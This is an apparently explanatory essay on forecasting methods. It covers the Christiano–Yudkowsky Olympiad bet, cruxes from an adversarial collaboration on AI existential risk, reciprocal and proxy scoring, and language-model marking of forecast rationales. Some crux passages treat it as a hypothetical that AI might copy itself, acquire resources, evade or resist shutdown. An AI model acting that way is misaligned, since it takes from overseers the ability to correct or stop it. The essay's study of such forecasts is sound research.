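The result lends some support to Yudkowsky's belief that the future is hard to predict, as Christiano had said beforehand it would. But this belief includes no mechanism, so a surprising delay would have supported it just as well, and it doesn't help predict which abilities will arrive early. Confidence in steady progress could also lead people to a higher probability as easily as an expectation of jumps could. One commenter took Yudkowsky's side for other reasons, and thought that most people working in deep learning would go above 16% too. By the time AI won gold, a reader of the post had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

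The bet didn't use evidence about the steps towards gold, so the two men could have tested their views better by forecasting those steps too. As an invented example, suppose the smooth view gave an 80% chance that silver would come in an earlier year than gold, if gold came at all, and the abrupt view gave 40%. The silver in 2024 would then have favoured the smooth view by two to one and cancelled the credit that Yudkowsky earned from the gold.

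Christiano recorded how a gold medal would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise to far more powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. He added that the changes would be smaller if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. That condition matches the 2025 result, so by his own rule he should update by less than the full amount.

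### Looking for cruxes

Statements like these turn an event into a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to find cruxes for a much larger dispute than the one about the Olympiad. The institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

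The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven participants were sceptical, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about the risk, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended most of them. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

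Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and suggested cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and the staff turned 33 of them into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each. For four questions, participants spent about an hour. They gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it did not.

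The discussion changed few minds. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

### Measuring a crux

A good crux has to be reasonably likely to surprise the person and has to matter if it does. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two in a measure called the value of information. Let P be someone's current probability of catastrophe and c the probability of the crux event. Let a be the probability of catastrophe if the event happens and b the probability if it does not. For these numbers to be consistent,

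c × a + (1 − c) × b = P.

In their example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be found able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if that happened. If it does not happen, her estimate has to fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%.

The next step is to measure the size of each change on a logarithmic scale:

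D(x) = x × log(x/P) + (1 − x) × log((1 − x)/(1 − P)).

This is the improvement that Alice should expect in a logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, if she moves from P to x and x is right. The value of the crux is the average of the two possible changes, weighted by their probabilities:

c × D(a) + (1 − c) × D(b).

With logarithms to base 10, Alice's crux is worth 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or 0.0045, which matches the published figure. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 to her, so her crux has about 2% of the maximum value.

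The researchers used logarithms because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Even so, the sceptics' cruxes could not have large values. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot expect more than a 10% chance of moving to 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then be above 0.1%.

### The strongest cruxes

The table shows some of the highest-ranked cruxes. Each figure is a group's median, so the numbers in a row may not be consistent with each other the way one person's would be.

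| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.04% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1.35% |
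| The same finding | Sceptical | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | Sceptical | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | Sceptical | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |

For both groups, the best crux was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. Participants probably assumed that such people would only do so after seeing convincing evidence. That is sensible, but this kind of crux shows whom participants trust rather than what they expect to happen. The median sceptic would not change their own view at all if the safety researchers changed their minds.

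The question about METR's findings did most to bring the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake, whose forecast is 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, whose forecast is 22.9%. Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% after a positive finding and fall to 19.4% without one, while Blake's would barely change. The gap between them, now 22.7 points, would widen to about 30 points or narrow to about 19. Blake thinks a positive finding is 15% likely and Yael thinks it is 31.5% likely, so the researchers use a compromise of 22% and expect the gap to shrink by about 5%, to 21.5 points.

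The compromise matters because, by Yael's own numbers, the gap should not shrink on average. Yael's possible future estimates average 22.9% (0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4), as they must. The expected narrowing comes from Blake's belief that a positive finding is less likely than Yael thinks. The crux works as a test because Yael and Blake disagree about what METR will find by 2030 as well as about 2100.

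Many popular talking points turned out to be poor cruxes. In both groups, the median participant would not change their estimate if US economic growth averaged 4% or more until 2030, or if the government required testing of AI systems before release. Participants disagreed about what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year by 2070. Ten thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close, so an economic boom would not show that either group was right.

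Most of the cruxes remain open until 2030, but recent events bear on a few. One was whether yearly corporate investment in AI would fall to a quarter of its 2021 level or less. The concerned group thought this 12% likely and the sceptics 5%, and it would have roughly halved both groups' estimates. Given the spending on AI infrastructure that Matthews reports, such a fall now looks much less likely. Since neither group expected one, its absence should raise their estimates only slightly.

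The Olympiad result has less bearing on this dispute than its fame suggests. It came sooner than either group in the 2022 tournament expected, with median dates for a first gold of 2030 among the experts and 2035 among the superforecasters. But in the collaboration, even a question about AI solving new mathematical problems had no value as a crux for the median sceptic and little for the median concerned participant. The sceptics also thought AI was more likely to solve such problems than the concerned group did, at 20% against 10%.

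The METR question is harder to settle from the news because it requires an evaluator to conclude that the best AI systems have all three abilities. An incident in which a system showed only one of them would not be enough.

### Testing a number and testing the reasoning

A bet rewards whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, whatever their reasons. Stating conditional probabilities for a crux commits people to a connection between their evidence and their conclusion. If a sceptic says the risk is low because nobody has observed dangerous abilities, but would keep the same estimate after METR observed them, readers can tell before anything happens that the stated reason cannot be the basis for the estimate.

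Both groups in the collaboration thought it important whether AI systems would tend to seek resources and protect themselves whatever their goals were. Yet two questions on the subject had no value for the median participant in either group. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the wording was at fault, and one participant said that researchers could easily stage the kind of demonstration one question asked for. So a crux with no value may mean that a reason is insincere, or only that the question captures it badly.

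The same calculation works for Christiano's statements about Olympiad gold. If AI had an 8% chance of winning gold, and a win would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, then a failure to win should have lowered that probability to 23.7%. The bet's value was then about 0.8% of the maximum, less than the concerned group's best cruxes but more than most of the others. The comparison is loose because his larger question was about the timing of transformative AI, not catastrophe.

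A crux tests only whether someone's beliefs are consistent with each other. A sceptic whose forecast moves to 1% after a finding by METR has shown that the stated reason was sincere, but 1% may still be far too low or too high. The Olympiad bet, by contrast, compared forecasts with an actual outcome.

### Whether people update as they said

One objection to cruxes is that people may not change their minds as promised. The experts in Tetlock's study often defended their beliefs after a forecast failed. In the collaboration, some answers changed before any event had tested them. One question was about two disasters in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on the question, it was 17%. Their median without the disasters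 was about 23% both times, so the disasters raised their estimate of the risk the first time and lowered it the second.

Such disasters could be evidence that AI is dangerous, or they could frighten governments into acting in time, so either answer is defensible. But a conditional forecast that changes direction with more thought is a poor guide to what the person will believe when the event occurs. Rosenberg and colleagues also dropped 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, because they were logically inconsistent. They note that there is little evidence on whether people make conditional forecasts well, and that forecasters don't get the clear feedback on them that they get on ordinary forecasts.

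Some evidence points the other way. The concerned group said that AI regulation would lower their median estimate from 25% to 18%. During the project, governments and the public began paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, and three concerned participants lowered their estimates partly for that reason, one of them from 60% to 30%. These changes were in the direction that the group's answers implied, though this was not a proper test because no crux had resolved.

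People can also have good reasons to change their forecasts by more or less than they said they would. For example, a question about whether an AI resists being shut down covers both a program that technically meets the definition and one that holds off a powerful government. Participants who expect danger may imagine the alarming case when they answer, while sceptics imagine the harmless one. If the alarming case then happens, a sceptic who promised a small update may reasonably make a large one.

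The Forecasting Research Institute could check this in 2030 by asking the same participants for new estimates after the cruxes resolve. It would also have to ask what else had changed their minds, since seven years of other news will have affected their views. Participants whose estimates don't change after an event they said would change them should then have to explain what their original estimates were based on.

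## Scoring forecasters against each other: reciprocal scoring

Most of the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration won't be resolved until 2030, and nobody can score the forecasts of catastrophe until 2100. Scores that come decades later can't help readers decide whom to trust now. Instead of waiting for the outcome, reciprocal scoring compares each forecast with other people's forecasts, which organisers can collect within days.

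*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method and tested it in two studies. Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two panels that don't communicate. Each person's prize shrinks with the squared distance between their forecast and the other panel's median. If that median is 12%, someone who forecasts 10% loses 4 points and someone who forecasts 20% loses 64.

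In 1936, the economist John Maynard Keynes described a similar contest, in which entrants win by choosing the faces that other entrants find prettiest, so they have no particular reason to choose their own favorites. Reciprocal scoring therefore works only if something makes the truth the best guess about what others will say.

### Three forecasters and one prize

Karger and colleagues explain this with an example. Anna, Bob and Charlie each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same number.

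If all three say 0, anyone who switched would break the match and lose the prize, so 0 is an equilibrium. The same argument applies to 100 million and 500 million, so the prize alone gives no reason to prefer the careful answer.

Karger and colleagues remove the two lazy equilibria by adding assumptions. They assume that Anna always works hard, that the others know at least one forecaster does, and that the prize is worth the effort. They also assume that everyone believes anyone who works hard will reach the same answer, which they call a common prior. Bob and Charlie now know that somebody will say 500 million, so each can win only by saying it too.

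This argument only partly applies to the method organisers would use, which compares the panels' medians. One hard worker is enough when everyone has to match, but one person hardly moves a median. If ten of the twelve people on each panel say 100 million, both medians are 100 million and the lazy majority wins the prize. So most of each panel has to work hard and expect the other panel to do the same. Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, where he argues that if good forecasters know the panel contains many poor ones, everyone will converge on a poor answer. For this reason, Karger and colleagues want panels of people who know each other to be excellent.

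The common prior also ensures that forecasters who work hard all reach the same number, and the example assumes that this number is the most accurate.

### Why honesty can pay

A more general model in the same paper lets forecasters care about both the truth and the prize. Someone who puts in effort e sees the true value θ plus random noise with variance 1/e, and then reports f. Apart from the cost of the effort, the person loses

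α(f − θ)² + π(f − m)²,

where m is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much the person cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize. The best report is a weighted average of the person's estimate of θ and their estimate of m, with weights α and π.

In the model, everyone's evidence is noisy but centred on the truth. A forecaster whose evidence points to 40 should therefore expect both the truth and the others' average to be about 40. Reporting 40 minimises both parts of the loss, so the honest report is best. A larger prize makes people work harder, which reduces the noise in their evidence.

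A forecaster who knows something the other panel doesn't may score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues give the example of an article in an uncommon language that the other panel is unlikely to read. They suggest using large panels. If each of 50 people on the other panel has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. With 12 people, it is 28%. Anyone who finds the article still has to convince enough of the panel to move the median.

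In the 2022 existential risk tournament, some AI experts may have heard about Google's Minerva before the superforecasters did. Under reciprocal scoring, an expert who thought the superforecasters had not heard about Minerva would have had a reason to forecast as if it did not exist.

### A comparison with ordinary scoring

To test whether reciprocal scoring makes forecasts less accurate, Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 people ten questions whose answers would be known within four weeks. The questions covered COVID-19, the weather, share and oil prices, and earthquakes. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first competed for $100 prizes for forecasts close to the actual outcomes. The second competed for the same prizes for forecasts close to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, who answered the same questions. The third, a control group, could win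 $100 only in a random draw.

In the table, lower scores are better, and 0 is the control group's mean. The middle column uses only each person's central estimate. The last column uses five points from the range of outcomes the person considered possible.

| Group | People | Median score, central estimates | Median score, whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
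| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For central estimates, scoring against superforecasters improved accuracy about 95% as much as scoring against outcomes, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two groups. For whole ranges, it improved accuracy about two-thirds as much, and chance was a less likely explanation for the difference (p = 0.03). Both groups were clearly more accurate than the control group.

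However, the people paid to predict the superforecasters weren't especially good at it. On seven of the ten questions, the group paid to predict events had a median closer to the superforecasters' median. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the superforecasters' median was about 75,000, compared with 122,000 and 118,000 for the other two groups. Most people in the reciprocal group probably just predicted the events as well as they could. The instructions had told them that this was the best way to win, because superforecasters are very accurate.

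So the experiment shows that expecting a reciprocal score can make people try harder, but not that they can work out what a better-informed panel thinks. The questions were also about the near future, with past data available for each. Two panels forecasting transformative AI would have much less evidence that could lead them independently to similar forecasts.

### Thirteen policies nobody could test

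In the second study, two panels predicted each other's forecasts on questions with no known answer. In August 2020, two teams of highly accurate forecasters, 22 people in the final sample, spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19. They then estimated how many would die under each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies.

The forecasters had to assume that the government introduced each policy immediately. An ordinary conditional question, such as how many people will die if there is a mask mandate, doesn't isolate the mandate's effect, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when a pandemic is severe. The same problem affects cruxes about AI regulation, which governments are more likely to pass if AI looks dangerous.

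The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be identical rankings. Together, they expected a three-week stay-at-home order to save 27,500 lives in 2020, a mask mandate 20,750, and the mass production of masks 16,500. They expected all three at once to save 48,000 lives, less than the 64,750 from adding the separate estimates, presumably because each policy leaves fewer infections for the others to prevent. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to save no lives that year.

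Researchers who later studied similar policies with real data broadly agreed that contact tracing and bans on large gatherings did relatively little, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that their version of the order was considerably stricter than many of those tried in the United States. Alexander wouldn't be too impressed by agreement with the research, because forecasters could match the research by finding the best published paper and copying its results, and two teams that did this would also agree with each other.

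The forecasts of total deaths are easier to check. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by 29 September. The forecasters had given only a 5% chance that deaths would exceed 300,000 in the whole year. Their agreement about policies was therefore not evidence that they understood how the pandemic would develop.

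After the tournament, 19 forecasters answered an anonymous survey about their tactics. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. Seven of the 19 also said they had used their own team's median to guess the other team's, even when they might have thought it inaccurate. This tactic works best when both teams make the same mistakes.

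### Honest opinions and stand-in outcomes

Other scoring methods also use people's answers in place of an outcome. Dražen Prelec introduced one in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Someone who gives answer k receives

ln(x_k / g_k) + α Σ x_j ln(y_j / x_j).

Here x_j is the share of people who give answer j, and y_j is the share that the person being scored predicted. The geometric mean of people's predictions for answer k is g_k, and α is a positive weight. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted, and the second penalizes inaccurate predictions of the shares.

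Suppose organisers ask a large group whether transformative AI will arrive by 2040. Nearly everyone predicts that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Everyone who said yes gets ln(0.3 / 0.2), or 0.41, and everyone who said no gets ln(0.7 / 0.8), or −0.13. With α set to 1, predicting 20% lowers a forecaster's score by 0.03, while predicting 30% would not have lowered it.

This encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes in an early date will usually think that belief is more common than a sceptic would. That person should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than people predict on average, and so expect to gain by saying it. The proof requires a large group and, as with reciprocal scoring, a common prior.

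A person with a minority view can do well under the truth serum, but not when scored against a median. However, the truth serum tests sincerity, so a mistaken belief that is surprisingly common earns the same credit as a correct one. Karger and colleagues cite research in which the method made people more honest in online surveys.

Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed a closer relative of the Brier score in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017). Organisers use a proxy z, their best available estimate of the event's probability, and give a forecast p the score

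(p − z)².

The proxy could be the average of other people's forecasts, perhaps moved further from 50%, since the average forecast of partly informed people is often too close to 50%. If the proxy z equals the true probability q on average, with variance v, then a forecast p has an expected score of (p − q)² + v. As with the Brier score, only (p − q)² depends on the forecast, so both scores rank forecasters the same way on average.

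For example, suppose an event has a 75% probability and the proxy is also 75%. Scored by squared distance from the proxy, a forecast of 80% gets 0.0025 and one of 60% gets 0.0225, a difference of 0.02. With Brier scores, the 80% forecast is better by 0.12 if the event happens and worse by 0.28 if it doesn't, so its average advantage is also 0.02 (0.75 × 0.12 − 0.25 × 0.28). Scoring against the proxy gives this difference regardless of whether the event happens. But if the proxy is wrongly set at 50%, the 60% forecast gets 0.01 and the 80% forecast gets a worse score of 0.09, even though it is closer to the true probability.

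### What an early score can add

A boom can't improve a forecaster's score if organisers calculate it before the outcome is known. In the earlier imaginary example, Forecaster A gave "fast" a 90% chance on all ten questions, while Forecaster B gave it 90% on eight and 40% on two. If a boom had made "fast" the correct answer to all ten, A would have had the better Brier score. Organisers could instead score both forecasters against a panel, using the average squared distance between their forecasts and the panel's median.

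| Panel's median forecasts | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on the eight, 50% on the two | 0.034 | 0.004 |
| 90% on all ten | 0 | 0.05 |

However the questions resolve, B wins if the panel also saw that two of them were different, and A wins if the panel expected fast progress on all of them. A boom can therefore still affect the scores, because the panel's members have lived through the same years of fast progress and may have learned to expect more of it.

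Forecasters can also predict the forecasts of people they disagree with. Karger and colleagues describe a version by Scoblic and others, who identified four schools of thought about China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school would say. In a dispute about AI, organisers could ask sceptics to predict the median forecast of people worried about catastrophe, and vice versa. Someone who gets this badly wrong probably doesn't understand how the other side reasons, or how widely its conclusion is shared.

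Testing whether someone understands an opposing view is a different use of the method and needs different panels. When the method is used to produce accurate forecasts, each panel must be unable to guess the other's leanings, or its members will copy them instead of studying the question. A test of understanding needs a panel whose view is known, and predicting that panel perfectly shows only that a person understands its view.

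### Scoring explanations

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose extending reciprocal scoring to explanations. They point out that a forecaster with a bad theory can be "right for the wrong reasons", and one with a good theory can be wrong. Since no outcome settles which explanation is best, they suggest that teams judge each other's explanations and try to predict those judgments. The results would arrive within days, as they do with forecasts.

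They add a check against events. A team sends its explanation to forecasters on the other team, who can then revise their probabilities. If a reader moves from p to p + Δ and the outcome is y (1 or 0), the explanation earns

(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²,

averaged over all readers. This is the improvement in the reader's Brier score. An explanation that moves someone from 40% to 60% earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 if the event happens and loses 0.20 if it doesn't. Teams that persuade people of false things therefore lose points.

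This check can still reward epistemic luck. In the 2022 tournament, some teams argued that quantum computing might speed up AI. If that argument had raised a reader's probability of a high benchmark score from 40% to 60%, it would have earned 0.20, the same as a correct argument about competition between rich companies. Over many questions, a team could do well just by making readers expect faster progress.

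The two measures are more useful together. If the other team judged an explanation weak beforehand and it still improved readers' forecasts, a grader should suspect luck. If the other team found an explanation convincing and it made forecasts worse, either the argument was misleading or the outcome was unlucky, and the grader would need more questions to tell which. Karger and colleagues say that teams should treasure cases where persuasive explanations make forecasts worse, because they can learn from them. The proposal doesn't test whether teams can predict each other's judgments of explanations.

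### When panels share an error

The main objection to all these methods is that panels that share a mistaken belief will reward each other for it. The more general model, in which forecasters care about both the truth and the prize, avoids this problem by assuming that everyone's evidence is centred on the truth.

Suppose instead that a benchmark score will reach 95%, but the evidence available to both panels points to 65%. Individual estimates vary around 65 with a variance of 25. A typical forecaster's expected squared distance from the other panel's average is then about 25, while the expected squared error is 925 (30² + 25). If a bigger prize makes everyone work twice as hard, the variance halves. The squared distance falls to about 12.5, but the squared error only falls to 912.5 because the estimates still centre on 65.

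A forecaster who sees the mistake has little reason to say so. In the model, someone who believes the probability is 95%, expects the others to say 65%, and cares equally about the truth and the prize will report 80%. Someone with the same beliefs who cares only about the prize will report 65%.

Forecasts of AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 show how far the two kinds of score can differ. The table uses three forecasts from the discussion of Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet, with the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who put the chance at 2.3%, as the panel.

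| Forecast | Brier score after AI won gold | Squared distance from the superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | 0.85 | 0.003 |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 0.71 | 0.019 |
| Commenter, 30% | 0.49 | 0.077 |

The order is reversed, and using the experts' 8.6% as the panel forecast gives the same order. A reader who relied on reciprocal scores in 2022 would have trusted the commenter least, though one surprising event doesn't prove that 30% was the best estimate.

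Karger and colleagues acknowledge the objection in their 2022 proposal, writing that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". One of their two partial remedies, which they call shadowing, is to ask each team to predict both the event and the other team's forecast on every question that will eventually resolve. Once enough questions have resolved, graders can see in which fields the panels' agreement was a good guide to events. The large misses on AI benchmarks would then be a reason to discount the same panels' agreement on later AI questions.

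In the other remedy, blindspot spotting, each team predicts where the other team thinks forecasters are most likely to be surprised. This could bring a neglected possibility into the discussion, but only if at least one team has thought of it. Karger and colleagues say they don't know whether so much second-guessing would improve forecasts or make them worse.

Choosing panels that use different methods might help more. Two teams of superforecasters who look up the same base rates are likely to make similar errors. If one panel extrapolated measured trends and the other studied how companies decide what to spend, their agreement would be better evidence that their forecasts were accurate. But the panels would know each other's leanings, so organisers would have to ask for their honest forecasts and not pay them to match each other.

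### Scores from the 2022 tournament

The organisers of the existential risk tournament used reciprocal scoring on questions about the distant future. Most of the prize money was for things other than predicting extinction, according to Astral Codex Ten.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the forecasters who best predicted other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If skill at predicting people's views goes with skill at predicting events, this is a reason to trust the lower estimates. Finding the same pattern for every source adds little support, because the participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear and biological dangers.

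Another explanation, unrelated to skill, is that people often assume others think as they do. Suppose the median estimate of some risk is 1%, and everyone guesses a median halfway between that and their own estimate. Someone who believes 25% guesses 13% and misses by 12 points. Someone who believes 0.1% guesses 0.55% and misses by less than half a point. The sceptic scores much better, even if the true risk is 25%.

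A later paper on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), supports this explanation. It found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Those participants misjudged how unusual their views were, but that doesn't make the views wrong. Researchers could separate skill from projection by using questions on which most participants gave high probabilities. If people were projecting, those with high estimates would predict others better on these questions, whereas the low estimators would still do best if they were more skilled.

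The same paper casts doubt on one hope behind reciprocal scoring. In 2022, Karger and colleagues expected that people who would soon learn how well they had predicted others would be more careful about distant events. Yet the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts only for the long run, and four months of discussion barely moved either side. The COVID-19 teams had agreed much more closely, but they were two similar groups of accurate forecasters, whereas the tournament included experts and superforecasters with very different views.

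The scores measure how well people predict each other's forecasts, which people who share a view can do easily. The scores therefore could not have shown that the superforecasters were underestimating AI. For the date of AI's first Olympiad gold, the superforecasters' median was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. A participant who predicted both medians correctly would have had a perfect score on them, although AI won gold in 2025.

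The gap between the groups was a better clue. Their dates were five years apart, so at least one group had to be wrong by at least two and a half years. But no one could tell from the gap which group was wrong, or that both dates were too late.

Using the scores to choose advisers in 2022 might have made matters worse. The scores favoured people with low estimates of risk. The superforecasters gave lower estimates of AI risk than the experts did, and they also underestimated AI progress more. Giving extra weight to the people who best predicted others' forecasts would probably have shifted the forecasts of AI progress in the wrong direction.

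Researchers can use the 38 questions with known answers by 2025 to compare each participant's skill at predicting others' forecasts in 2022 with their later accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't include this comparison in its summary of the results. It does report that accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with estimates of risk, whereas participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates. The choice of whom to trust about long-run dangers therefore depends on which measure one uses. A useful comparison would treat AI and climate technology separately, because an average could hide the errors on AI.

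## Scoring the quality of written explanations

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed in 2022 that teams of forecasters judge each other's explanations. A group that includes Karger and Tetlock has since tried a cheaper method. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 55,463 rationales from a forecasting tournament and mark each one for sixty patterns of reasoning, such as using past frequencies or ignoring contrary evidence. They call these patterns explanation quality markers and tested whether they predicted accuracy.

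If the method worked for AI forecasts, readers could use it to find people whose results are better than their reasoning, without waiting years for more results.

### Earlier work with word counts

Researchers had already found that good and bad forecasters write differently. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. The accurate ones wrote longer justifications, used more numbers, expressed more uncertainty and wrote more about the past. Good forecasters tended to use phrases such as "it is likely", while poor ones tended to use phrases such as "will continue to". A program given only the text could tell which group a forecaster belonged to about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

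In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, a manuscript later published under another title, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) looked for forecasters' use of comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases. One tournament question asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another used a comparison class, noting that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, which gives a rough idea of how often such launches happen.

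Researchers trained a program to recognise comparison classes in forecasters' rationales from words such as "last", "average" and "year". In four years of tournament data, forecasters who scored higher on this measure were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.32. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.28 with a measure of how far forecasters dealt with conflicting considerations, as indicated by words such as "however".

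Programs of this kind recognise words and can easily miss the meaning of a sentence. A language model can look for a pattern described in ordinary English, so researchers can test many more kinds of reasoning.

### How the markers work

The rationales came from a tournament on world politics and economics that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Karvetski and colleagues kept only the first rationale each forecaster wrote on each yes-or-no question, and only if it had at least ten words. Most of the excluded rationales were updates or stock phrases such as "Affirming prior forecast", which appeared more than 37,000 times.

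The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, received the question, the forecaster's probability and rationale, and definitions of all sixty patterns. It gave each pattern a mark of 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence, and 2 for clear evidence. Marking all the rationales cost about $400.

Ten patterns were too rare to use. Karvetski and colleagues combined the other fifty into one composite score:

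score = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₀z₅₀.

Here z is the mark for a pattern, measured in standard deviations from the average, w is the pattern's weight, and b is the score of an average rationale. The weights come from LASSO, a regression method that sets weak weights to zero. For single forecasts, b was −0.045. A rationale would score −0.045 + 0.023 + 0.019 = −0.003 if it were one standard deviation above average for matching the forecast (weight 0.023), one below average for extreme confidence (weight −0.019), and average on everything else.

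The researchers divided the questions into five groups and scored each group with weights fitted to the other four, to avoid using a question's outcome to score forecasts on that question.

### Accuracy against the local crowd

The accuracy of a single forecast was measured against the local crowd, the median of the previous eleven forecasts on the question. The score is the crowd's Brier score minus the forecaster's, so a positive number means the forecaster did better.

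Suppose the crowd gives an event a 0.6 probability, a forecaster gives it 0.8, and the event happens. The crowd's Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and the forecaster's is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, so the forecaster's score relative to the crowd is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. If the event does not happen, that relative score is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28.

Even if 0.8 is exactly the right probability, the forecaster loses to the crowd one time in five. The expected gain is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.04, and the standard deviation is 0.16. Nobody could predict most of that variation by reading the rationale. Over 20 independent questions, the standard deviation of the average result falls to about 0.036, so differences in skill become easier to see. Karvetski and colleagues therefore also compared each forecaster's average accuracy over a season with that of other people on the same questions.

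Comparing forecasters with a crowd stops them from gaining just by choosing easy questions, but it doesn't remove the effect of a boom. If the crowd gives a probability of 0.6 to rapid gains on each of ten AI benchmarks and all ten happen, someone who says 0.8 every time beats the crowd's score by 0.12 on each question, whatever their reasons.

### What the scores predicted

The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with accuracy. The older text analysis combined 122 measures, including the one for comparison classes.

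| | Single forecasts | Forecasters over a season |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation quality markers | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Older text analysis | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Length of rationale (square root of word count) | Less than 0.01 | 0.24 |

A correlation of 0.51 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy between forecasters, and a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation between single forecasts.

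The next table gives weights for some of the patterns. The two columns use different units, so only weights in the same column can be compared.

| Pattern | Weight for single forecasts | Weight for forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast matches the rationale | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| Considers how much time is left | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Agrees with a teammate | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Calls the outcome inevitable or impossible | 0.011 | 0.014 |
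| Expresses extreme confidence | −0.019 | 0 |
| Looks only for evidence that supports one outcome | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Oversimplifies | −0.005 | −0.036 |
| Considers only the present case | 0 | −0.027 |
| Identifies a cause and explains its effect | −0.003 | −0.010 |

Most of this agrees with the usual advice to forecasters. Before the explanations were marked, Karvetski and colleagues predicted whether each pattern would go with better or worse accuracy. Of the 36 patterns that were clearly related to forecasters' accuracy, 34 matched their predictions. One exception was complaining that a situation is too complex to forecast, which good forecasters did slightly more often.

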